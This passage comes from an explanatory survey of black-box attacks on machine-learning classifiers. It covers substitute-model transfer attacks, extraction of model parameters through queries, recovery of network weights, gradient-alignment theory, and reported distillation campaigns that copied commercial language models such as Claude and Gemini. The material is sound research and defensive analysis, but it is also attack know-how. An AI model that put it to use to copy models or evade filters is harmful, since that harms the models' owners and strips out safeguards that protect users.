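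| Queries | Amazon, neural network | Amazon, logistic regression | Google, neural network | Google, logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 87.44% | 96.19% | 84.50% | 88.94% |
| 2,000, with both refinements | 95.68% | 95.83% | 91.57% | 97.72% |
| 6,400 | 96.78% | 96.43% | 97.17% | 92.05% |

The most often quoted figures from this work, 96.19% and 88.94% after 800 queries, both come from the logistic regression, which was the better substitute at that number of queries. Papernot and colleagues later found in Amazon's documentation that its service also used logistic regression. The substitute was therefore the same type of model as Amazon's, and that type is especially easy to fool. The researchers could not find out what type Google used.

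The refinements helped only in some cases. With the neural network, 2,000 refined queries did almost as well against Amazon as 6,400 basic ones, but nearly 6 points worse against Google. The logistic regression did better against Google with the refined queries but gained nothing against Amazon.

### How to read the success rates

Papernot and colleagues attacked digit classifiers that three technology companies' services had trained on data the researchers uploaded to their own accounts. The results are sometimes misread as showing that the attack defeated the companies' own image-recognition products. Ilyas and colleagues point out that the Google service, the Prediction API, learned from whatever data a customer supplied. Google's ready-made image classifier, the Cloud Vision API, was a different target, trained on large amounts of the company's own data. The experiment was still a real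 test of black-box access, because the companies chose the models and did not reveal their parameters. It provides much weaker evidence about classifiers trained on large and varied collections of photographs.

The permitted change was also large. Pixel values in MNIST run from 0 for black to 1 for white, so an ε of 0.3 allows each pixel to move by almost a third of the range. A white stroke can darken to 0.7 while the black background lightens to 0.3, which cuts the contrast between them from 1 to 0.4. People can usually still read such a digit, and Papernot and colleagues say the changes did not affect human recognition, but they report no test with human readers. They also do not report how often the targets failed after random changes of the same size, a comparison that would show how much of the success came from the substitute and how much from the damage to the image.

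Another objection is that the reported "transferability" is the share of altered images that the target mislabels, including images it would have mislabelled anyway. This is correct but makes little difference. MetaMind's classifier was wrong on about 5% of unaltered images. Even if it also mislabelled all of those after they were altered, the attack still turned at least 83% of its correct answers into wrong ones. The same calculation gives at least 96% for Amazon and 88% for Google, at 800 queries.

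Papernot and colleagues trained the substitute on labels alone. They discarded the confidence values that Amazon's service returned, so hiding those scores would not have stopped the attack. NIST (2025) incorrectly states that they trained the substitute "with score-based queries".

### Later tests on stronger targets

Other researchers have since run the attack on different targets, usually to compare it with a method of their own. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, wanted to show that an attacker could do better without a substitute. They used a public implementation of Papernot and colleagues' attack, with 150 seeds and five rounds of new points. They gave the substitute the same architecture as the target, which should have made the attack easier.

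*Defending Against Adversarial Attacks Using Random Forests* (2019) uses the attack to test a defence and also reports its results against undefended networks. The paper counts only images that the target labelled correctly before the change, so its rates exclude errors the target would have made anyway. Both papers also run tests on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs of animals and vehicles in ten classes. All the rates below are for untargeted attacks, and ε is a fraction of the full pixel range.

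| Source | Target | ε | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papernot and colleagues | MetaMind's digit classifier | 0.3 | 84.24% |
| Chen and colleagues | Digit network | 0.4 | 40.6% |
| *Defending Against Adversarial Attacks Using Random Forests* | Digit network | 0.4 | 45.7% |
| Chen and colleagues | CIFAR-10 network | 0.4 | 76.1% |
| *Defending Against Adversarial Attacks Using Random Forests* | CIFAR-10, AlexNet | 0.03 | 19.2% |
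| *Defending Against Adversarial Attacks Using Random Forests* | CIFAR-10, AlexNet | 0.1 | 47.2% |
| *Defending Against Adversarial Attacks Using Random Forests* | CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 0.03 | 13.1% |
| *Defending Against Adversarial Attacks Using Random Forests* | CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 0.1 | 70.3% |

The two later digit tests used the same network design and had similar results. Success rates in both were about half that of the MetaMind test, even though larger changes were allowed. Much of this difference may be due to the quality of the target. The digit network in the 2019 test was 99.2% accurate, so it made less than a sixth as many mistakes on unaltered digits as MetaMind's classifier. But Papernot and colleagues had a 76% success rate in local tests at ε = 0.4 with matching architectures, well above the 40.6% that Chen and colleagues found under similar conditions, so details of training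 probably matter too.

On photographs, the success rate depends heavily on ε. Chen and colleagues report a rate of 76.1%, but with every colour value allowed to move by 40% of its range, which would visibly damage most photographs. At ε = 0.03, close to the usual limit for this dataset, the attack fooled VGG-16, a widely used image network, only 13.1% of the time. Even with ten times as many seeds as in the original digit experiment, the substitutes were only 42% to 46% accurate, compared with 83.2% and 93.5% for the targets.

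Targeted attacks, in which the attacker chooses in advance which wrong class the model should give, did even worse. Using the fast gradient sign method, Chen and colleagues succeeded 7.48% of the time on digits and 11.48% on CIFAR-10. A classifier that answered at random would give the chosen class 10% of the time. A more powerful method of altering the images raised the rate to 26.74% on digits but lowered it to 5.3% on CIFAR-10.

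*DaST* (2020) trains a substitute without any real data, so an attacker does not always need seed examples. It was tested on MNIST with targets that returned only labels and with targets that returned confidence values. Untargeted attacks developed on its substitute succeeded 4% to 16% more often than attacks developed on a pre-trained model, depending on how the attacker altered the images.

Scaling the attack up to ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes, is harder. An input to one common ImageNet network has 268,203 values, over 300 times as many as an MNIST digit. Chen and colleagues argue that a substitute for such a network would need comparable capacity and an enormous number of synthetic queries, and they left the attack out of their ImageNet comparison. Ilyas and colleagues say targeted attacks on ImageNet classifiers need around a million queries or more, whether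 they use substitutes or estimate the slope for one pixel at a time. Neither group measured the substitute attack at that scale, so these are informed estimates.

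## Other ways to copy a model, and how close a copy must be

Papernot and colleagues' better copy of MetaMind's digit classifier got only 81% of the digits right, which made it too inaccurate to succeed as a rival product, but most of the images they altered with its help fooled the target. How close a copy must be therefore depends on what it is for. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes three standards that a copy can meet.

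### Accuracy, fidelity and functional equivalence

Let f(x) be the target's full output for an input x, meaning its confidence in each class, and let f̂(x) be the copy's. "Top" means the class with the highest confidence.

- Task accuracy is the chance that the copy gives the correct class y: Pr[top f̂(x) = y].
- Fidelity is the chance that the copy gives the same class as the target: Pr[top f̂(x) = top f(x)].
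- Functional equivalence means that the outputs match on every possible input: f̂(x) = f(x) for all x.

Accuracy and fidelity are averages over a collection of inputs, so a copy can have high fidelity on ordinary photographs and low fidelity on altered ones. Functional equivalence requires the same output on every input. A copy that computes 4a + 2b − 6 makes the same decisions as the small filter, so its fidelity is 100% on any collection. But it doubles the blocked item's score from 0.5 to 1, which raises the confidence from 62% to 73%, so it is not functionally equivalent to a filter that returns confidences.

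A copy's accuracy can differ from its fidelity when the target makes mistakes. Suppose the target is right about 90 inputs out of 100. A copy that is right about all 100 agrees with the target on only 90, so its fidelity is 90%. A copy that is wrong about ten different inputs, and right about the rest, is as accurate as the target but disagrees with it on 20 inputs, so its fidelity is 80%.

Jagielski and colleagues call copying a model for economic gain theft, and copying it to prepare another attack reconnaissance. A copy that makes no mistakes would suit a company that wants a rival product, but it would not help an attacker who wants adversarial examples, because it lacks the target's errors that the attacker needs to find.

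The attacker's copy doesn't have to be perfect. The fast gradient sign method uses only the sign of each component of the gradient, and a rough copy can get most of those signs right. This fits Papernot and colleagues' finding that a substitute's accuracy is a poor guide to how well its adversarial examples transfer to the target.

### Solving for the parameters

Some targets return enough information for an attacker to calculate the parameters without training anything. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, showed this for logistic regression, which turns a score s into a confidence p with the formula p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)). Anyone who sees the confidence can reverse the formula:

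s = ln(p / (1 − p)).

This quantity is the log-odds. If the small filter returns its confidence that an item should be blocked, the same three queries that work on raw scores are enough to copy it.

| Input (a, b) | Confidence | Log-odds | Parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.047 | −3 | constant: −3 |
| (1, 0) | 0.269 | −1 | weight of a: −1 + 3 = 2 |
| (0, 1) | 0.119 | −2 | weight of b: −2 + 3 = 1 |

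From the three decimals shown, the attacker gets −3.01, 2.01 and 1.01. The label-only search described earlier took 26 queries and gave only the ratio of the weights.

With d features, the model has d weights and one constant, and each query gives one linear equation in these d + 1 unknowns. So d + 1 queries are enough to solve for them, provided that no equation follows from the others, which random inputs almost guarantee. The attacker can choose all the queries in advance and send them in one batch. The number of queries doesn't depend on how much data the target was trained on.

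Tramèr and colleagues copied logistic regression models trained on public datasets, using 41 queries per model on average and 113 at most. The copies gave the same predictions as the originals on every test input and on 10,000 random inputs. Each copy would have cost less than ten cents at Google's minimum price at the time, $0.50 per thousand queries.

The method also works on neural networks, but the equations are no longer linear. The attacker has to search for parameters that fit the answers, and the search can end with an imperfect fit. For a small network with 2,225 parameters, 1,112 queries gave a fidelity of 98.17% on test data and 94.32% on random inputs. With 11,125 queries, both figures were above 99.9%.

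Papernot and colleagues' smooth substitutes copied decision trees badly, but Tramèr and colleagues found a way to copy them using the confidence values they return. Every input that ends at the same leaf gets the same confidence value, often one that no other leaf shares, so the value can identify the leaf. The attacker changes one feature at a time and notes where the value changes to reconstruct the tree's rules. Against trees hosted by the company BigML, the attack took 1,150 queries in one test and 4,013 in another, and the copies matched the targets on all tested inputs. As in Papernot and colleagues' experiments, the researchers had trained these targets in their own accounts.

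All these attacks assume that the attacker knows or can work out the type of model. They also rely on confidence values. With labels alone, Tramèr and colleagues still matched several types of model on more than 99% of the input space, but needed up to 100 times as many queries.

Copying a model first can greatly reduce the number of queries an attack needs. An earlier attack could reconstruct recognisable faces from a face-recognition model's training data with about 20,600 queries per face, so reconstructing all 40 people in the dataset would take roughly 800,000. Tramèr and colleagues copied the model with 41,216 queries, then reconstructed all 40 faces from the copy without querying the target again.

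### Letting the target label public data

Solving equations becomes impractical when the target has millions of parameters, so attackers go back to training a copy. An attacker can collect many real, unlabelled inputs, rather than altering a few seeds, and have the target label them. Knockoff Nets attacks neural networks this way. Jagielski and colleagues classify it as an attack that aims for task accuracy and uses the target's confidence values.

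They tested the general approach on a much larger target than any mentioned so far, an image classifier with 193 million parameters trained on a billion Instagram pictures. The simulated attacker had the 1.3 million ImageNet photographs but not their labels. After the target labelled all of them, the best copy had a top-5 fidelity of 96.24%. (Top-5 figures are more lenient than ordinary ones because they use the five classes that a model ranks highest.) At the commercial price that Ilyas and colleagues reported, the labels would have cost about $3,100.

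Most of the copy's agreement with the billion-picture model did not come from querying it. Jagielski and colleagues also trained the same kind of network on ImageNet's own labels, without querying the target, and its top-5 fidelity was 95.11%, so the target's 1.3 million answers had added about one percentage point. With a tenth of the photographs, the target's answers added slightly more, raising fidelity from 84.96% to 86.36%.

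Unlabelled data can make a much bigger difference when queries are scarce. In semi-supervised learning, the attacker has the target label a few inputs, then trains the copy on those labels and on the copy's own predictions for the rest. Jagielski and colleagues tested one such technique, MixMatch, on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. The table shows ordinary fidelity on test images.

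| Dataset | Training data for the copy | 250 queries | 4,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | Queried images only | 79.5% | 94.7% |
| SVHN | Queried and unlabelled images | 96.4% | 97.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | Queried images only | 53.6% | 87.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | Queried and unlabelled images | 88.8% | 94.0% |

On both datasets, 250 queries plus unlabelled images produced a better copy than 4,000 queries alone. But the unlabelled images were the target's own training images, which is an unusual advantage, so an attacker who had to gather similar images elsewhere would probably do worse.

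### Copies that need no queries

The ImageNet control experiment also shows that an attacker can copy a model without contacting it. Two models that learn the same task from good data will agree on most ordinary inputs, because both are usually right. An attacker can therefore train a substitute on labelled examples of the task or, if they have none, download a public model that does the same job.

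Public models are especially useful when the target's developers started from one. Jagielski and colleagues note that many image classifiers and language models are adapted from public models. If the attacker adapts the same model, parts of the copy may be close to the target from the start.

This approach leaves nothing in the target's logs, but the attacker can't measure the copy's fidelity without querying the target. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (Foerster, Mullins and colleagues, 2024) also cites earlier findings that copies trained on data from outside the target's domain do significantly worse.

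An attacker who can query the target but has no suitable data can generate inputs instead. In data-free extraction, the attacker trains a second network, called a generator, to turn random numbers into inputs for the target to label. *DaST*, the attack on digit classifiers that used no real images, worked this way. This avoids data collection but takes more queries, because the generator has to learn which inputs are informative while the copy is learning from them, so the early queries are likely to be less useful.

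### Why two trainings never give the same model

Jagielski and colleagues tested how high a copy's fidelity could be when the attacker had every advantage. They gave a simulated attacker the target's exact training images and settings for Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes. The attacker used the target to label the images, then trained copies on them. The copies still differed from the target because a network starts from random parameters and sees its training examples in random order.

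| Inputs | Fidelity with different random choices | Fidelity with the same random choices |
|---|---|---|
| Test images | 93.4% | 93.7% |
| Altered images | 67.1% | 73.6% |
| Random noise | 60.2% | 65.7% |

Even with identical random choices, fidelity hardly improved on test images. Jagielski and colleagues attribute the remaining differences to graphics processors, which do not always carry out the same calculation in the same way.

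Jagielski and colleagues conclude that a trained copy could not agree with the original model on more than about 93.4% of inputs. Foerster and colleagues repeat the figure as a maximum, but it applies to one dataset, Fashion-MNIST, and one kind of network. In Jagielski and colleagues' house-number experiment, a trained copy reached 97.6% agreement. The Fashion-MNIST models were right only about 90% of the time, and two models can disagree more often on pictures that are hard for both to classify.

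Agreement on altered images matters more to someone planning an evasion attack. A copy that agrees with the target on 93% of ordinary images may agree on only two-thirds of altered ones. The transfer rate of an untargeted attack can differ from this agreement rate, because the attack still succeeds when the copy and the target give different wrong answers.

### Recovering the weights of a network

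Jagielski and colleagues got past this limit by calculating the weights directly. Their method works on networks built from ReLUs, units that output zero when their input is negative and pass it on unchanged when it is positive. The output of such a network is made of flat pieces joined at bends, and each bend occurs where one unit switches on or off.

Suppose a network has a single hidden unit that computes the small filter's score, and that the network's output is

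3 · max(0, 2a + b − 3).

The attacker holds b at zero and measures the output and its slope at two points. At a = 0, the output is 0 and the slope is 0. At a = 4, the output is 15 and the slope is 6. Extending the two straight lines until they meet puts the bend at a = 1.5. Each slope takes two queries, and a fifth query at a = 1.5 confirms the result. Searching for the bend by repeated halving would take many more queries to be as precise.

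At the bend, the attacker measures a slope change of 6 in the direction of a and 3 in the direction of b, so the unit's weights are in the ratio 2 to 1. The position of the bend gives the constant. The attacker can't tell this network from one that computes 1.5 · max(0, 4a + 2b − 6), but this doesn't matter because the two give the same output for every input.

A realistic network has many units, so the attacker searches along a line for intervals that contain only one bend. They must also work out on which side of each bend the unit is active, which is called sign recovery. Once they have the hidden units, they can find the final layer by solving a set of linear equations.

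| Parameters in the digit network | Approximate queries | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| 12,500 | 150,000 | 100% |
| 25,000 | 300,000 | 100% |
| 50,000 | 600,000 | 100% |
| 100,000 | 1.2 million | 99.98% |

Jagielski and colleagues extended the attack to 400,000 parameters by adding a short round of training to correct numerical errors. This took 4.8 million queries, about 12 per parameter, and gave a fidelity of 99.31%. Every adversarial example they made on the copies also fooled the targets, including the larger networks.

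This attack works only if the network has a single hidden layer and the target returns its raw outputs, before converting them to confidences, to about 16 significant digits. In a deeper network, the attacker can't easily tell which layer a bend comes from, and small errors in one layer grow in the next.

Carlini and colleagues later extended weight recovery to networks with up to three hidden layers. Foerster and colleagues report that a three-layer network with only 1,110 parameters took about 228,000 queries, or roughly 200 per parameter. Recovering the signs was very slow because the method tried every combination of signs in a layer. Canales-Martínez and colleagues replaced this search with small input changes that mainly affect one unit at a time.

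Foerster and colleagues combined the two methods in 2024 and found that most of the repeated sign tests were unnecessary. If a unit's sign was still uncertain after about 15 tests, it was seldom clearer after 200. Dropping the extra tests made sign recovery up to 14.8 times faster, but the whole attack only about 1.2 times faster, because nearly all the time now goes into finding the sizes of the weights. Recovering a digit-recognition network with two hidden layers took 98 minutes, compared with at least 150 before. That network has 16,721 parameters, less than a ten-thousandth as many as the Instagram-trained classifier.

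### Copying commercial language models

Companies accused of copying large language models allegedly trained their own models on the originals' answers. In this technique, called distillation, a "student" model learns from the outputs of a "teacher". Developers routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones, but the dispute is about distilling someone else's model without permission.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (February 2026) describes frequent attempts to copy Google's Gemini models. One campaign used more than 100,000 prompts, apparently to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. Google attributed the attempts to private companies and researchers around the world. In 2025, it saw no direct attacks on frontier models by the state-backed hacking groups it tracks.

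Later that month, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). It attributed 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax. Anthropic based its attributions on network addresses, account data and, in some cases, other companies' observations. Just Security reports that OpenAI made a similar accusation against DeepSeek to a committee of the US House of Representatives.

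The alleged scale grew quickly. In a September report, Anthropic named seven Chinese developers and attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone, according to Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026). That is more than 100 times the number of queries in the ImageNet experiment. Anthropic also accused Moonshot of secretly forwarding its customers' requests to Claude, which would have given Moonshot a supply of realistic queries.

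The US government made broader claims the same month. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI accuse six companies of distillation and call it the core of the companies' development strategy. They say DeepSeek copied one group of models between late 2024 and mid-2025, but that group includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which didn't come out until August and September 2025.

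OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September, describes attempts to extract the hidden reasoning of the company's models. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* reports 16,000 requests from over 4,000 users in two days, but not how many succeeded. OpenAI linked the core of the activity to people associated with Moonshot, but Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, points out that the company offered no hard evidence. Moonshot had denied in July that its Kimi K3 model was produced by distillation.

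These are mostly accusations by competitors, and Anthropic also uses them to argue for export controls. The numbers are counts of exchanges, so they don't show how many answers were used in training or how much those answers affected the resulting models. The ImageNet control is a reason for caution, because a student model may agree with its teacher largely for reasons other than copying.

The alleged purpose was also to compete. Google says that distillation mainly threatens developers and doesn't typically put ordinary users at risk. A company building a rival product has good reason to discard the teacher's wrong answers, while an attacker looking for adversarial examples would want the copy to learn them. Anthropic has a separate safety concern, which is that the new model may have the original's dangerous abilities without its safeguards. If so, someone could misuse it directly without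 needing to attack Claude.

Anthropic said on 12 October that, by its own estimate, new safeguards had cut the data harvested from Claude by about 90% to 99%, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. Some copying may have moved to other models. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* cites anonymous sources who claim that the restrictions pushed DeepSeek and Moonshot towards OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, but nobody has published logs or training data that would confirm this.

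## Why an attack on the copy works on the target

A change to an input transfers when it pushes the copy and the target in roughly the same direction. Demontis and colleagues turned this idea into a formula for how much of an attack's effect remains when the attacker works from a copy.

### One step along the copy's gradient

Let ℓ be the target's loss and ℓ̂ the copy's. Close to an input x, the loss behaves almost like a straight slope, so a small change δ to the input brings the target's loss to about

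ℓ(x + δ) ≈ ℓ(x) + δ · ∇ℓ(x).

The dot between δ and the gradient means multiplying their matching entries and adding up the results. The attacker wants this sum to be as large as possible but cannot see ∇ℓ(x), so they use the copy's gradient instead. If the perturbation budget ε limits the straight-line (Euclidean) length of the change, the best change for the copy is a step of length ε along its gradient:

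δ = ε · ∇ℓ̂(x) / ‖∇ℓ̂(x)‖.

The double bars stand for length, so the division keeps only the gradient's direction. Putting this δ into the first formula gives the rise in the target's loss:

Δℓ ≈ ε · ‖∇ℓ(x)‖ · cos θ,

where θ is the angle between the two gradients. The cosine is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and negative when they point in opposing directions. An attacker who could see the target would have a cosine of 1, so the cosine is the share of the white-box effect that a black-box attacker keeps.

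The small filter blocks an item when its score, 2a + b − 3, is above zero. For an item that should be blocked, Demontis and colleagues use minus the score as the loss, so a rise in the loss is an equal fall in the score. The formula is exact for a linear filter. The target's gradient has length √5, or about 2.24, so a white-box attacker with ε = 0.3 can lower the score of the blocked item (1.5, 0.5) by 0.67, from 0.5 to −0.17. The table compares that attacker with two who work from imperfect copies.

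| Copy's weights | Cosine | Altered item | Target's score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1), same as the target | 1 | (1.23, 0.37) | −0.17 | passes |
| (1, 1) | 0.949 | (1.29, 0.29) | −0.14 | passes |
| (1, −1) | 0.316 | (1.29, 0.71) | 0.29 | blocked |

The copy with weights (1, −1) has the wrong sign for b, so the attacker raises b and loses half of what they gained by lowering a. To get the item through, the attacker must gain more than 0.5 of the possible 0.67, so the attack works with any copy whose gradient is within about 42 degrees of the target's (a cosine above about 0.75).

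The formula does not include the copy's constant. A copy that computes 2a + b − 10 would be inaccurate, because it would let this item and most others through, but its gradient would point in exactly the right direction. This is one reason Papernot and colleagues could use copies that classified digits badly to build effective attacks.

The cosine is the right measure of how well an attack transfers only when the size of the change to the input is measured by Euclidean length. Under the max norm, only the signs of the gradient matter, so an attack computed on the copy with weights (1, 1) works as well as one computed on the target.

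### Gradient size, alignment and variability

Demontis and colleagues identify three quantities that affect transfer.

The size of the target's input gradient, ‖∇ℓ(x)‖, depends on the target alone. When it is large, a small change to the input raises the loss a lot, whichever copy the attacker uses. Developers can reduce it through regularisation, which penalises a model during training for complexity, meaning the model's capacity to fit its training data closely.

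Gradient sizes can be compared only between models trained with the same algorithm. For example, doubling the small filter's parameters doubles both its gradient and the blocked item's score, so the attacker still needs to make the same change to the item.

Gradient alignment, the cosine in the formula, is measured between two models, so it can rank different copies of the same target. Liu and colleagues had already noticed that models with similar gradients tend to share adversarial examples, and the derivation gives a reason for this. But a real black-box attacker cannot calculate the cosine, because it requires the target's gradient.

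The variability of the copy's loss describes how much that loss would change if the attacker trained the copy on a different sample of similar data:

V(x) = E[ℓ̂(x)²] − E[ℓ̂(x)]²,

where E is the average over training samples. A complex copy can have bumps in its loss that come from the particular examples it learned from. An attacker who climbs one of these bumps may find an input that fools the copy but not the target, which has no bump there.

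### Digits, Android malware and faces

Demontis and colleagues tested the three quantities on evasion and poisoning attacks. For each type of classifier, they trained a simple version with strong regularisation and a complex version with little or none. The types included neural networks, logistic regression, support vector machines and random forests.

| Attack | Task | Training data | Largest attack | Copies that transferred best |
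|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Telling 8s from 9s | 5,900 images each for target and copy | Euclidean change of 5 | Simple ones |
| Evasion | Detecting Android malware | 30,000 apps | 30 added features | Simple ones |
| Poisoning | Telling 8s from 9s | 500 images | 125 added examples | Mostly those as complex as the target |
| Poisoning | Recognising one person's face | 300 images | 20% of the training data | No clear difference |

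In the evasion test on digits, the attacker trained each copy on separate images with their ordinary labels and never queried the target. Copies trained on only a fifth of those images transferred about as well as copies trained on all of them. Within each type of classifier, simpler targets had smaller gradients and resisted white-box attacks better, and simpler copies produced attacks that transferred better. The copies with the most variable loss were the least effective. The alignment between the copy's gradients and the target's predicted how close the black-box attack came to the white-box one.

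A disadvantage of simple copies for the attacker is that fooling a simple model usually takes a larger, more visible change to the image. A complex model has more places close to the original image where its answer changes.

The malware test used about 5,000 malicious and 120,000 legitimate apps. Each app was represented by a list of yes-or-no features, such as the permissions it requested. The attacker could add features but not remove them, so that the malware would keep working. The main results matched those on digits, except for random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees.

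Random forests were easy to fool on digits. One tree labelled an image an 8 if a certain pixel was above 0.002, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the attack raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028. An attack limited by Euclidean length changes nearly every pixel a little, so it is likely to cross a threshold like this in many trees. The attack on malware changed only a few features and did not affect most of the trees.

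In poisoning, the attacker wants to raise the target's loss on clean data after the target has trained on the poisoned examples. This is harder to calculate because every change to a training example also changes the model. The same formula applies if ℓ stands for this later loss, but the best choice of copy is different. Alignment was highest when the copy was about as complex as the target, although simple logistic and ridge models (both linear classifiers) also transferred well to linear targets. Low variability mattered less, and among support vector machines the more variable copies did better. Demontis and colleagues suggest that the loss in poisoning is already fairly stable for most classifiers, so alignment matters more.

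The evidence for poisoning is weaker. With face images, the difference between simple and complex copies was not statistically significant for any type of classifier, perhaps because the training sets were small.

In some poisoning tests, attacks computed on a copy did more damage than those computed on the target itself. This is impossible under the formula, since the cosine cannot exceed 1, but it happens in practice because the real loss is curved and the attacker takes many steps. The attacker may find a better attack on a smooth copy than on a target whose loss has many small peaks where the search can get stuck.

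### Transfer between types of model

Three years before this work appeared at a conference, Papernot and colleagues measured how well attacks transfer between neural networks, logistic regression, support vector machines, decision trees and nearest neighbours, all trained on the MNIST digits.

They first tested transfer between models of the same type. They split 50,000 training images into five separate sets and trained one model of each type on each set. Logistic regression models misclassified more than 94% of the adversarial examples made on one another, and neural networks at least 49%. The other three types were less vulnerable to examples made on models of their own type. The filter's formula predicts strong transfer between logistic regressions, because two of them trained on similar data will have similar weights, and each model's gradient has the same direction at every input.

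Papernot and colleagues then trained one model of each type on all 50,000 images and tested the attacks across types. For most types of copy, they used the fast gradient sign method at ε = 0.25. The support vector machine misclassified 91.43% of the examples made on the logistic regression model, and the decision tree misclassified 87.42%. The neural network was the most resistant target, with error rates between 0.82% and 38.27% depending on the copy. An ensemble that took a majority vote of all five models still misclassified up to 44.14% of the examples.

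The examples made on the decision tree are not comparable with the rest, because the method for attacking trees could not be adjusted to make changes of the same size. Its average total change was about a tenth as large as for the other model types. Low transfer from the tree is therefore weak evidence that trees make bad copies.

Logistic regression works well as a copy, which fits Demontis and colleagues' finding that attacks worked out on simple models transfer well. The formula cannot explain the results on decision trees, though, because a tree has no gradient. Thresholds very close to 0 or 1, like the one in the random forest, explain those results more directly. *Adversarial Vulnerability Transcends Computational Paradigms* (2026) concludes that using hand-designed image features does not defend a classifier against attacks worked out on neural networks.

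### Small cosines in deep networks

The models in Demontis and colleagues' tests were small. In *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023) measured alignment between modern image networks and found much lower values. The average cosine between a ResNet-18 copy and a VGG-16 target, two different network designs trained on CIFAR-10, was only 0.141, which would be too low for a copy to work on the small filter.

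The attacks still transferred to VGG-16, which misclassified 42.3% of the altered images when each colour value could change by 4 steps on the 255-step scale, 71.4% at 8 steps and 90.6% at 16.

This is less surprising because a cosine of 0.141 is far better than guessing. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and two random directions in a space that large typically have a cosine of 0.02 or less. Under the Euclidean formula, a cosine of 0.141 means the attacker needs a step about seven times as long as a white-box attacker would. That step can still be small, because tiny white-box changes are usually enough to fool a network with thousands of inputs. The attack also took many small steps and recalculated the copy's gradient after each, so the cosine at the original image applies only to the first step.

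For a longer path, the attacker also needs a smooth copy, one whose gradient changes little from point to point. Zhang and colleagues trained copies in many ways and compared how well smoothness and gradient similarity predicted the attack's success. The table shows the range of correlations across four CIFAR-10 targets, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

| Property of the copy | Correlation with success at 4/255 | Correlation with success at 16/255 |
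|---|---|---|
| Gradient similarity to the target | 0.86 to 0.92 | 0.59 to 0.82 |
| Smoothness | 0.42 to 0.61 | 0.70 to 0.77 |
| Accuracy | 0.03 to 0.29 | −0.26 to −0.11 |

Gradient similarity matters most for small changes, and smoothness matters more as the permitted change grows. Together they accounted for 69% to 92% of the variation in success, including results from a second dataset of larger photographs. The copy's accuracy was a poor predictor of success, but Zhang and colleagues had deliberately kept all the copies reasonably accurate, so this does not show that an attacker could use a very inaccurate one.

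*Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates* (2020) also found that gradient similarity alone does not explain how well attacks transfer. Its experiments compared attacks made using copies at different stages of training. Transfer peaked partway through training and then declined, but in many cases gradient similarity stayed about the same, so something else about the copies must have changed.

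### Shared features

The formula shows that aligned gradients lead to transfer, but not why separately trained models should have aligned gradients. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) proposed that the models learn the same fragile patterns from the data.

They define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

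E[y · f(x)] > 0.

It is robustly useful if it still agrees after the attacker has made the worst change δ that the budget allows:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] > 0.

A non-robust feature helps a model classify ordinary inputs, but an attacker can make it misleading with a small change to the input. It might be a faint texture that people do not notice but that is more common in photographs of cats than of dogs. Ordinary training rewards a model for using any feature that helps it classify, including such a texture. Two models trained on similar photographs will probably both use it, so an attacker who alters the texture to fool one is likely to fool the other.

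To test whether such features exist, Ilyas and colleagues chose a wrong class for each image in a training set. They altered each image slightly until an ordinary network assigned it to that class, then relabelled it with that class. To a person, the altered images look like normal photographs with the wrong labels. The researchers trained new networks on these images alone and tested them on unaltered photographs with correct labels.

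| Training images | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on a reduced ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, wrong class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, wrong class chosen by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the strongest evidence. Under the fixed rule, all images of one class receive the same wrong label. If dogs are labelled as cats, for example, a network that learned from the visible content would get the test photographs of dogs wrong. Random guessing would be right about 10% of the time on CIFAR-10. The network's 43.7% accuracy must therefore come from the slight alterations, which contain patterns that also occur in real photographs of the assigned class.

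Ilyas and colleagues then linked this to transfer. They trained five network designs on images altered with a ResNet-50, using the fixed rule. When trained normally instead, the designs that had learned most from these images were also fooled most often by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples. The shared-features account predicts this result, but five designs are a small sample, and some designs might simply be better at picking up faint patterns of every kind.

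Some adversarial examples do not fit this account. Nakkiran constructed examples that deliberately do not transfer, and a network trained on them cannot learn to classify ordinary images. Ilyas and colleagues take this as support for their explanation of transfer, but it also shows that a model can be vulnerable without using non-robust features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs", blind spots specific to one set of weights, so finding one in the copy does not help an attacker fool the target.

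*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) disputes how useful non-robust features are. It argues that if they were as useful as natural features, a model should be able to learn good general representations of images from them alone. This objection matters less for transfer, because the copy and the target are usually both classifiers trained in similar ways. An attack that exploits a pattern only such classifiers use would still fool both.

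### Where the boundaries lie

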